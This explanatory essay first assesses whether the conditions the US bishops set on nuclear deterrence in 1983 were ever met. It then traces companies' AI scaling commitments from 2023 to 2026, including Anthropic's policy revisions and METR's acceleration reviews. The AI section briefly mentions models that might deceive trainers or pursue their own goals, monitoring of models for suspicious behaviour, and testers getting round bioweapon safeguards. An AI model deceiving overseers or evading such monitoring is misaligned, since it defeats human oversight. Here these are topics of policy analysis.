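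If possession is wrong because it includes an intention to commit mass killing, the officer's position is much worse. His job is to be ready to fire on command, and if he is willing to do so, he shares the intention. If he has secretly decided to refuse, he is deceiving his superiors, and the screening that the Holy See's diplomats described in 2014 is meant to find people like him. He could tell his commanders and ask for other work, but American law grants discharge as a conscientious objector only to those who oppose all war, not just nuclear weapons. In 1983 the bishops asked for legal protection for people who object to particular wars or weapons, but Congress never provided it.

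Engineers have a little more moral latitude, since the same person may maintain warheads one year and help dismantle them the next. Wester asked for a public conversation and for "life-affirming jobs" such as cleaning up contaminated sites and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but he did not tell laboratory workers in his archdiocese to resign. Matthiesen had been blunter in 1981, when he urged workers at the Texas plant to consider leaving.

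No Church authority seems to have settled whether Catholics may serve in nuclear forces. Rome had issued no rule for them when Francis died in April 2025, and the Holy See's diplomats addressed their 2026 statements to governments. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo requires a chain of responsibility that holds to account those who design, authorise and use weapons in an age of AI, so he clearly does not think that only presidents are responsible for them. But if a launch officer asks a chaplain whether he may report for duty, the answer will depend on the chaplain's own view of why possession is wrong.

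## Whether the disarmament condition was ever met

By 2014, the United States had given up about four-fifths of the nuclear warheads it owned when the bishops voted in Chicago. The Holy See's diplomats still wrote that year that governments had not met the condition for accepting deterrence. They may have been right, depending on whether the bishops had asked for fewer weapons, for the elimination of all of them, or for a government that sincerely wanted to eliminate them.

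### Warheads since 1983

| Warheads in military stockpiles | Peak | 1983 | 1993 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 31,300 (1967) | about 23,300 | about 11,500 | 3,700 |
| Soviet Union, later Russia | about 40,000 (1986) | 30,000–40,000 | 20,000–30,000 | 4,400 |

The American figures up to 1993 are official. Moscow has never published its totals, so the Russian figures are outside estimates, and those for 1993 differ widely. The 2026 figures come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026) and leave out about 2,400 retired warheads that the two countries have not yet dismantled.

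The United States cut its nuclear stockpile in bursts. When the bishops first reviewed their acceptance of deterrence in 1988, the stockpile was almost exactly as large as it had been in 1983. It fell by about 10,000 warheads between 1990 and 1993, and nearly halved again between 2003 and 2008. Since about 2017 it has barely changed.

Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, counted 12,187 warheads worldwide in January 2026, down from a peak of about 70,000 in 1986. The total is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling weapons they retired earlier. Warheads awaiting dismantlement no longer deter anyone, so the number that armed forces could use matters more for the bishops' purposes. That number rose by about 130 during 2025, to 9,745. Dismantlement is slowing, and Kristensen and Korda think that new warheads may soon outpace it.

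*Reconsidering the Morality of Deterrence*, written nearly three decades after the letter, argues that the deep cuts had not reduced destructive potential in proportion, and that carrying out the existing attack plans would still cause tens of millions of immediate casualties. A few hundred large warheads are enough to wreck a country, so removing the first 20,000 reduced the damage a war would do much less than removing the last few hundred would. The cuts did leave fewer weapons that could be lost, stolen or set off by accident.

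### What became of the six recommendations

In paragraph 191 the National Conference of Catholic Bishops made recommendations specific enough to check.

| Recommendation | What governments did | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Halt new nuclear weapons systems | Never agreed a general halt; the INF Treaty banned one class of missile from 1988 to 2019 | Not met; all nine nuclear-armed countries are modernising |
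| Deep cuts | INF Treaty (1987), START I (1991), Moscow Treaty (2002), New START (2010), and large cuts outside any treaty | Largely met, but no treaty now limits the arsenals |
| Comprehensive test ban | Finished a treaty in 1996; the US Senate rejected it in 1999 | Not in force |
| Remove short-range weapons | Withdrew thousands in 1991 and 1992 | Largely met by the United States, partly by Russia; both are now building new ones |
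| Remove weapons likely to be overrun | Cleared forward bases in Europe and South Korea | Largely met; Russia is preparing bases in Belarus |
| Stronger command and control | Took bombers off alert, improved communications between the capitals | Partly met; more than 2,000 warheads remain on high alert |

The proposed halt failed most completely. Governments came closest to it in the 1990s, when the United States had stopped designing new warheads and Russia could not afford many new missiles. The United States is now replacing its land-based missiles, submarines and bombers at the same time. In 2025 it finished the first B61-13, a bomb meant for hardened targets and large areas.

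The United States and the Soviet Union made much more progress on deep cuts. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in December 1987, and by mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles under each other's inspection. In July 1991 Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed START I, which limited each side to 6,000 strategic warheads, counted by agreed rules. It also required the Soviet Union to scrap half of its SS-18 missiles, which fit the bishops' description of a vulnerable first-strike weapon as closely as the MX did. Both treaties required the destruction of missiles and launchers but not warheads, so most of the fall in warhead stockpiles came from decisions that each government made alone.

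START II would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, but it never took effect. The United States gave them up anyway, retiring the last MX in 2005 and leaving a single warhead on each Minuteman by 2014. Russia is building the Sarmat, a large silo-based missile that can carry many warheads, though Kristensen and Korda report that it is more than eight years late and has failed in most of its test launches.

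New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. This left nuclear arsenals without enforceable limits for the first time since the 1970s, according to *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control* (Kroenig and Marine, 2026). Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits while the two countries negotiated, but President Trump turned him down, according to Daryl Kimball's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Both accounts can be true, because such a deal would have promised much less than Putin proposed and would have lapsed in August.

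A failed coup in Moscow in August 1991 raised fears about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. On 27 September, Bush announced that the United States would bring home all its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missiles and take tactical weapons off its surface ships. Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later. This was almost exactly the kind of exchange the bishops had hoped their "independent initiatives" would produce.

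Moving so quickly meant that nobody agreed on inspections. Kristensen and Korda cite the head of US Strategic Command, who told Congress in March 2026 that Russia had about 4,600 warheads, 2,600 of them strategic. That leaves about 2,000 for shorter-range use. Russia has also deployed a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, to Belarus, and is preparing to station nuclear weapons there. On NATO's side, Britain plans to buy twelve aircraft that can carry American nuclear bombs, a role the Royal Air Force gave up in 1998.

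The US Senate voted 51 to 48 against the test ban treaty. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and American officials have accused China of resuming tests. The treaty cannot take effect until the United States and China ratify it.

A false alarm soon after the bishops voted showed the need for better command and control. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning satellite misidentified sunlight as American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are still on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian, so officers may again have only minutes to judge a warning.

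Artificial intelligence is a newer worry. Kristensen and Korda assume that armed forces use it mainly for maintenance, training and routine monitoring of nuclear forces, and not for targeting or launch decisions. Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations* quotes a May 2026 American report's promise to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases, both when informing and when carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This safeguard is sensible, but it doesn't give the human any more time.

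### Current American policy and the three tests

The bishops allowed deterrence only to prevent others from using nuclear weapons. The United States claims a wider purpose, since under the policy of Trump's first term it might answer a sufficiently serious non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, told senators in March 2026 that he thought this policy was very good.

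Colby is now reviewing American nuclear strategy. The Arms Control Association (2026) expects the review to give more weight to tactical weapons and limited strikes, and describes this as "an embrace of nuclear warfighting at the tactical level". Such a policy would clearly conflict with the first test and with the bishops' opposition to lowering the threshold for nuclear use. Supporters can reply that a president who can answer a small Russian strike only with an enormous one may not answer at all, and that Russian leaders know this. The bishops considered this kind of argument in 1983 and did not accept it.

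The same review might bring strategic policy closer to the bishops' letter. According to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), Colby wants to put less emphasis on "damage limitation", the requirement that American forces be able to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons in a massive attack. Dropping this requirement would ease the demand for more warheads and the incentive to fire early, both problems of counterforce targeting, even if the Pentagon planned more seriously for small nuclear strikes.

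Outsiders may not find out what the government decides. Colby said in August that he had no change of policy to announce and that the Pentagon would not release the review to the public (Breaking Defense, 2026). Withholding the review would make the public scrutiny the bishops wanted very difficult.

Sufficiency used to be easier to judge, because the United States had only one rival with an arsenal the size of its own. The American and Russian arsenals are still roughly equal, but China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, and Kroenig and Marine cite a projection of 1,500 by 2035. Some American strategists want enough weapons to deter Russia and China at the same time. Opponents expect both countries to respond by adding weapons of their own, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*.

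Arithmetic supports the opponents. If the United States has as many warheads as Russia and China combined, neither Russia nor China can match the combined total of its own two rivals. American planners would call this sufficiency, but Moscow and Beijing would see it as superiority. CSIS's *Trump’s New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control* notes that some analysts already think the current modernisation programme is too small.

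President Trump has suggested a much lower standard, telling Fox News before he met Putin and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that a country needs "only about ten" nuclear weapons. He added that deep cuts would be hard for him. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) quotes him as saying that China had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000. Giving up that many would still leave the United States with nearly three times as many as China.

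The bishops also wanted the government to judge each new weapon by whether it made disarmament more likely. Modernisation has sometimes passed this test in the short run. In 2010 President Obama promised large sums for the nuclear weapons complex, partly to win Republican votes for New START, and the Senate approved the treaty. The modernisation has continued since the treaty expired.

The planned lifetimes of the new weapons are better evidence of American intentions than the remark about 2065 that the Pax Christi bishops relied on in 1998. The Air Force expects its next land-based missile, the Sentinel, to serve into the 2070s. The Sentinel is at least four years late and about 81 percent over its original cost estimate, so the Minuteman missiles it replaces will stay in service until at least 2050. The government could retire these missiles early, but its plans indicate that it expects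 to keep a deterrent.

Diplomacy has done little to offset them. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they announced no arms-control talks or timetable, and that Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals. Kimball points out that in 2022 the same three countries, with Britain and France, had at least named a world without nuclear weapons as their ultimate goal.

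### Four verdicts

On the most favourable view, governments met the condition for a time. The bishops asked for deep cuts, and by 2010 the United States had cut its stockpile by more than three-quarters. The superpowers had abolished a class of missiles and removed most battlefield weapons from Europe, and nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Few people in 1983 would have predicted this much progress. The Norwegian defence minister Johan Jørgen Holst, whom Crisis Magazine quoted in 1990, credited deterrence with part of Europe's long peace but still called it "no more than a temporary expedient".

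There is solid evidence that nuclear arsenals were cut. The absence of nuclear war is weaker evidence, because much of it may be due to luck, as on the night in 1983 when Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a Soviet missile warning to be a false alarm.

*Nuclear Deterrence* (2015) concluded that governments had never met the condition, because every nuclear power had treated deterrence as an essential part of its security and none had used it to gain time for disarmament. It also argued that the nuclear powers had never seriously kept their side of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which other countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for disarmament. The best evidence for these conclusions is the quarter-century after 1989, when the United States had no rival of comparable strength and could have tried to negotiate the abolition of nuclear weapons at unusually low risk. It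 made large cuts but never adopted a programme for reaching zero.

The editors' "never" is too strong for some of the leaders. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev seriously discussed eliminating all their nuclear weapons within ten years, but the talks failed, mainly because they disagreed about limits on SDI. Reagan seems to have meant it. However, his officials and allies were alarmed and the war plans did not change, so the editors' claim is more accurate for governments than for presidents.

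Others think the condition was met and then lost, but they give different dates. Nancy Small, writing for Pax Christi in the Jesuit magazine America in 2003, thought the decline began with the 1997 presidential directive and became shocking after George W. Bush took office in 2001. Her main evidence was his rejection of the treaty limiting missile defences, his interest in new "bunker buster" warheads, and the Moscow Treaty of 2002, which let the United States and Russia store the warheads they took out of service. She called it a treaty of "nuclear reshuffling". Small was right that the treaty did not oblige Bush to reduce the American stockpile, but wrong about what would happen to the weapons, because he then cut the stockpile nearly in half.

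Kimball wrote in December 2026 that the major nuclear powers had made no progress on disarmament for "more than 15 years", which implies a later turning point of about 2010, when the United States and Russia signed their last nuclear arms treaty. This is slightly harsh, since official figures show that the American stockpile fell by about a quarter between 2010 and 2017. Kroenig and Marine's account of lost limits suggests February 2026. A reasonable reading is that negotiation stopped after 2010, American cuts stopped around 2017, and the legal limits ended in 2026.

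One could also argue that the condition can't be tested, because the bishops never set a deadline, a target number of warheads or a judge. A president could claim to be moving toward disarmament with 20,000 warheads or with 200. If any record would meet the condition, we would learn nothing by finding that it was met.

This criticism applies to the general condition but not to everything the bishops asked for. Anyone can check, for example, whether the Senate ratified the test ban. But the bishops never said how many of the six recommendations had to succeed, or whether failure on one mattered more than failure on another.

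Much of the disagreement comes from different readings of the condition. If it concerned direction, governments meet it when arsenals shrink and break it when they grow. By that test, they were not meeting it when the bishops adopted the letter in 1983, they met it from the late 1980s until some time in the 2010s, and they do not meet it now. The 1983 wording supports this reading best, because it describes a step toward progressive disarmament and names no end point.

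If the condition concerned the **destination** of disarmament, a government had to be aiming to eliminate its nuclear weapons. The bishops did not say this clearly until 1993. By that standard, *Nuclear Deterrence* is right, because a country can destroy five-sixths of its warheads and still intend to keep the rest permanently.

If the condition was about **sincere intention**, whether it was met depends on the president and is hard to know. Reagan might pass because of his hopes at Reykjavik, even though the stockpile was no smaller by then than in 1983, while George W. Bush's policy might fail even though he got rid of thousands of warheads. That result seems backwards if the concern is nuclear war. Intention is also a poor test of a policy that has to outlast any one leader.

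Even the direction reading faces a further difficulty. The bishops wanted deterrence to be a step toward disarmament, which seems to mean that it should help bring disarmament about. Governments did reduce their arsenals for a time, but they may have done so because the Cold War ended. If so, deterrence continued during the reductions without helping to cause them.

### Whether the letter caused any reductions

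When the letter appeared, the magazine *America* wrote that its real value would depend on whether the letter became a catalyst for a bolder approach in the following weeks and months. The first promising sign came on 4 May 1983, the day after the bishops voted, when the House of Representatives passed a nuclear freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. But the House had been debating the resolution for weeks, it was not binding, and the Senate rejected a freeze that autumn.

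The letter clearly affected Catholic opinion for a while. Andrew Greeley, a sociologist and priest, found that the share of American Catholics who thought the country spent too much on arms rose from about a third in 1983 to more than half a year later, while Protestant opinion hardly moved. This difference is good evidence of the letter's influence, because other events of that year should have affected both groups. It is less clear that the letter changed votes, since most Catholic voters supported Reagan's re-election in 1984.

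The bishops pressed hardest against the MX missile. They appealed to Congress in March 1985, but days later both houses released the money for 21 more. Later that year Congress limited the force in silos to 50, half of what the administration wanted. The bishops may have helped a little, but many members had their own reason to stop at 50, since nobody had found a safe place to put the missiles.

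The case that the bishops influenced the big reductions is weak. In November 1981 Reagan proposed abolishing intermediate-range missiles, and in May 1982 he proposed deep cuts in strategic weapons, both before the bishops had finished their first draft. The 1991 withdrawals, which followed the coup in Moscow, resembled the independent initiatives the bishops had urged, but Bush was more urgently concerned that a collapsing Soviet Union would lose control of its weapons.

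Some critics, including the 1990 Crisis Magazine writer who credited Western firmness, think following the bishops' advice would have prevented the cuts. Cardinal Casaroli, who had delivered John Paul II's 1982 message to the UN, reportedly attributed the sudden changes in Eastern Europe to Reagan's military build-up.

The INF Treaty is the best example for these critics. The bishops had noted that experts counted the Pershing II among the kinds of weapons the bishops opposed, yet the United States traded it away for a larger number of Soviet missiles. Without it, American negotiators would have had less to offer. But when the Pershings arrived in West Germany in late 1983, the Soviet Union first responded by walking out of the talks. Soviet leaders accepted the American terms only after Gorbachev came to power in 1985. The missiles may have been necessary for the treaty, but they were not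 enough to secure it. Nobody can know whether Gorbachev would have made the same offer if the United States had followed the bishops' policies.

### The cost of an interim policy that does not end

Suppose again, for illustration, that deterrence has a 1 percent chance of failing in any year, independent of the other years. The chance of getting through ten years without a failure is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 0.90, so the chance of at least one failure is about 10 percent. Over the 43 years since 1983, the chance of at least one failure rises to about 35 percent.

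| Assumed yearly chance of failure | Over 10 years | Over 43 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| 1 percent | 10% | 35% | 63% |
| 3 percent | 26% | 73% | 95% |

Someone who agreed in 1983 to 43 years of deterrence would have been accepting a 35 percent risk of war. Those years passed without one, but if the yearly rate has stayed the same, the risk over the next ten years is still 10 percent in 2026, the same as it was in 1983.

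This helps explain how an interim policy can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. At each review, the bishops could look a few years ahead and see about the same risk they had accepted before. If a 10 percent risk was tolerable in 1983, another 10 percent looked no worse in 1993. A reviewer who considers only the next decade will never find a reason to stop, although few people would have accepted the risk over the whole period at the start. A deadline or a limit on the total risk would have forced the bishops to consider the whole period.

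The combined risk stays limited if the yearly risk keeps falling. If the yearly risk had started at 1 percent in 1983 and halved every ten years, the combined risk would never exceed about 18 percent, however long deterrence lasted. A falling yearly risk gives practical meaning to the bishops' idea of a step toward something better. Warhead counts are an imperfect measure of this progress. A country can destroy thousands of stored bombs without making war any less likely, and taking missiles off alert can reduce the danger a good deal but leaves the count unchanged.

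The cumulative risk of nuclear war depends on the assumed yearly rate. In 2008 Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, estimated the yearly chance that a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis would lead to nuclear war at between 0.02 and 0.5 percent. Over 43 years, that adds up to a chance of about 1 to 19 percent, not counting other routes to war.

The 43 years without nuclear war since 1983 narrow the range of plausible yearly risks only modestly. Someone who in 1983 thought yearly risks of 0.1 percent and 1 percent equally likely should now put the odds at about 60 to 40 in favour of the lower one, because 43 years without nuclear war would be unsurprising with either. The same evidence counts more heavily against a yearly risk of 3 percent, which gave only a 27 percent chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long.

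Judging deterrence also requires estimating the dangers of a world without nuclear weapons, which might have more conventional wars between great powers, or a race to rebuild the bombs in a crisis. If those dangers were larger than the risk of deterrence failing, the totals in the table would not be a reason to disarm.

The bishops' view that deterrence was acceptable for now but not for long makes much more sense at some annual risks of catastrophe than at others. At 0.1 percent a year, four decades of deterrence carry less risk than one decade at 1 percent, so the demand that it be temporary is much less urgent. At 3 percent, the first ten years alone carry a one-in-four chance of catastrophe, and it is hard to see why the bishops should have accepted deterrence even for that long. Their position makes the most sense at around 1 percent, where deterrence might be worth the risk for a decade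 but probably not for half a century.

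## Conditions placed on AI scaling, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the essay *Core Views on AI Safety*. It concluded that Anthropic should build very powerful AI systems itself, although the company thought the technology might end in catastrophe. Anthropic expected AI to become far more capable within perhaps a decade, because models had improved steadily as developers gave them more computing power and data. It also believed that nobody yet knew how to train a very powerful system to be reliably honest and harmless.

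### Why careful developers would build dangerous systems

The argument starts with the claim that safety researchers need to work with models near the frontier, meaning the most capable ones that exist. Some of the worst problems may appear only in very capable models. A weak model can't deceive the people training it, for example, so researchers can't use one to learn how to prevent deception. Some remedies need capable models too. Anthropic trains Claude partly by having a model criticise and revise its own answers against written principles, which fails if the model is a poor critic.

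Frontier AI models cost so much to train that few organisations other than large companies can afford them, and other companies will train them even if the careful ones don't. Anthropic therefore thought it better for some of the leading developers to take safety seriously. Those developers could do safety research, show competitors good practice, and advise governments from experience.

Anthropic admitted that this could speed up the race it was worried about. It said it had trained a first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for research, and had begun to release it only when other companies' public models had nearly caught up. It also said that if safety turned out to be practically impossible, it would gather the evidence and sound the alarm so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. It did not say how much evidence that would take.

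The argument is weakest where it moves from research to competition. Researchers need access to frontier models, but they don't need to own a company that sells them, and a government could require developers to give outsiders access. The claim that others will build the models anyway also becomes truer each time a company acts on it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different defence in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He thinks the danger depends on how developers train and test their models, and on whether they hold one back when something looks wrong. He rejects the view that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, it matters a good deal who leads. But a careful company lowers the overall danger only if it removes more than it adds by making everyone go faster, and nobody has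 measured either amount.

In October 2023, two people outside Anthropic made a more reluctant case: Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center. Both had helped develop the idea of a responsible scaling policy, in which a developer names dangerous capabilities in advance and promises not to go past them without matching protections. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company.

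In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky wrote, "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now". He was much less sure about a partial pause, in which the most cautious developers would stop while others caught up and chips accumulated that could later be used to scale quickly. Scaling policies appealed to him as a compromise because people who doubt that AI is dangerous would not agree to stop now, but might agree on what to do if tests later showed that it is.

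In *Thoughts on Responsible Scaling Policies and Regulation*, Christiano also thought that a lasting, enforced, worldwide pause would reduce the risk further, though he expected it to be costly and politically difficult. He argued that policies like Anthropic's made it more likely that a pause would happen if protections weren't ready in time, and would give lawmakers something to build on. He did not accept them as a substitute for regulation, because some companies would never adopt them and nobody would adequately oversee those that did.

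Both men were defending a promise to stop under stated circumstances. Without that promise, a scaling policy mostly describes a company's safety work and is no longer much of a compromise with people who want a pause.

### The promises of 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level set the security and safeguards required for models of a given degree of danger. PC Gamer quotes the company's explanation that the system required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran its ability to comply. Anthropic expected the threat of a pause to motivate its staff to solve the safety problem, since doing so would let them resume. The policy allowed an exception only in extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state scaling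 recklessly, and only in consultation with governments.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, made a similar promise in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below them. The commitments contain no exception for the behaviour of competitors, but each company sets its own thresholds, and no one has the power to enforce them.

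OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework rated models from low to critical on several kinds of danger. With safeguards in place, a model had to rate medium or lower to be released and high or lower to be developed further. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it retained its commitment to halt development at the critical level until it had worked out adequate safeguards. But it added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. It would first confirm that the situation had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

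Anthropic had given itself a similar option in October 2024. Such a clause makes sense for a single company, because a model adds little danger if an equally dangerous one is already available. These clauses work badly when several companies have them, because the first to relax its safeguards gives the others a reason to do the same.

The table traces what happened to Anthropic's promise.

| Version | Change |
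|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Promises to pause training if the protections for the next level are not ready |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Keeps the promise, replaces fixed tests with an overall case for safety, and allows weaker safeguards if a competitor goes ahead without equivalent ones |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Drops the promise to define tests for each level before building models at the level below |
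| 2.2, May 2025 | No longer requires level 3 security to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Drops the general promise to pause and promises delay in two situations only |
| 3.1, April 2026 | States that the company remains free to pause at any time, and redefines the threshold for accelerated research |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Redefines that threshold again |

The promise had some effect before 2026. Anthropic first applied its level 3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Eight days earlier it had relaxed the rule on insiders, explaining that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of ordinary users getting round the safeguards, not from the few employees who could steal a model. The distinction is sensible, but relaxing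 a requirement just before having to meet it gives people reason to be suspicious.

### The 2026 revision

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy that set the threshold. Crossing it would only have required the company to explain how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. Anthropic was already publishing reports of that kind, so the timing is less suspicious than it looks.

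Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version now in force, separates the company's own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of these recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that the total danger depends on every developer, and that if one stopped to improve its protections while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research.

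Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. Both involve what it calls a highly capable model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay as needed until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It would then delay until its own protections were as good as theirs.

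That leaves out the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. In that case, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

According to Firstpost, Anthropic confirmed to Business Insider that it would no longer abide by its commitment to pause, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, call the revision the policy's most significant update yet. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some of them decided no AI company's safety promises could be relied on.

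The company's reasoning is plausible as strategy, because one developer's pause might achieve little. But Anthropic knew this in 2023, when its whole case for building frontier models rested on the premise that others would build them anyway. A promise to pause is easy to keep without competitors, so anyone reassured by it was relying on Anthropic to keep it when it had them. Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected to be unable to keep it, though it conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

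In exchange, Anthropic promised more disclosure. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months and has agreed to say when its models pose significant risks, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the board, must approve. These measures let outsiders see more of the danger, but they don't commit the company to stopping at any particular point.

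### The acceleration threshold of November 2026

One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns AI that speeds up AI development. Anthropic treats this as an early warning because, if each generation of models helps build the next one faster, the other dangers could arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

Anthropic counts the threshold as met if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts the threshold as met if the pace of progress doubles, as long as automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and the trend looks likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily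 double the pace, because progress also depends on other things.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, had already criticised how Anthropic judged this risk. The group grew out of Christiano's research centre and had helped to invent scaling policies. In May, METR (2026) wrote that it did not think Anthropic's February risk report "adequately supports its conclusion" on automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was too small and too coarse to show much about the level of risk.

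In its next public risk report, published in August, Anthropic said AI had less than doubled the pace of its research. It was less definite in the private version, where, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its central estimate was just below a doubling and it thought more than a doubling was "plausible". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from its figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

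METR published that review on 5 November together with a much larger study. Its staff had spent eleven weeks, from August to October, examining internal data at Anthropic and had interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

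*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

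Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information it removed could speed up other developers. That may well be true, and it shows a limit to outside review, because the evidence that would best show whether a company is accelerating dangerously may also help its competitors accelerate.

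Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it also had to describe the risk to investors. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares three versions of its filing:

- On 26 October the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November it admitted that this had already occurred in the past, and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
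- On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

The day before the last filing, Anthropic published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and judged, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. This is compatible with the filing because the policy covers a doubling that the company either observes or expects. Including expectations is wise, since measurements of finished models lag behind the research that produced them. But it means the public has to take the decision on trust. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

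Others had already reached the same conclusion from the available evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) thought the threshold had been crossed by the time METR's study appeared. She works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version. She also calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

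### What the threshold required

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. The policy listed work the company planned to do at that point. Anthropic would pursue ambitious research on security against the best-resourced attackers. It would log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It would systematically examine its models for dangerous tendencies, partly by studying their internal workings. Its own testers would have to become better at finding ways round its safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It would also publish progress reports and submit them to at least one independent reviewer.

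Anthropic started on some of this early and had launched the security projects by April. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal for its testers on 6 October, nearly three months ahead of schedule, after comparing an automated system with the outsiders' attempts to get past its biological weapons safeguards. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it also said it would bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. After the November decision, it said it was still "evaluating the implications" and would report further.

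The promises to delay probably did not apply in November 2026, because Anthropic could hardly have claimed to have the evidence needed to trigger either one. The first required clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a comparable model, and the second required strong evidence that every competitor that would soon have one had its risks under control.

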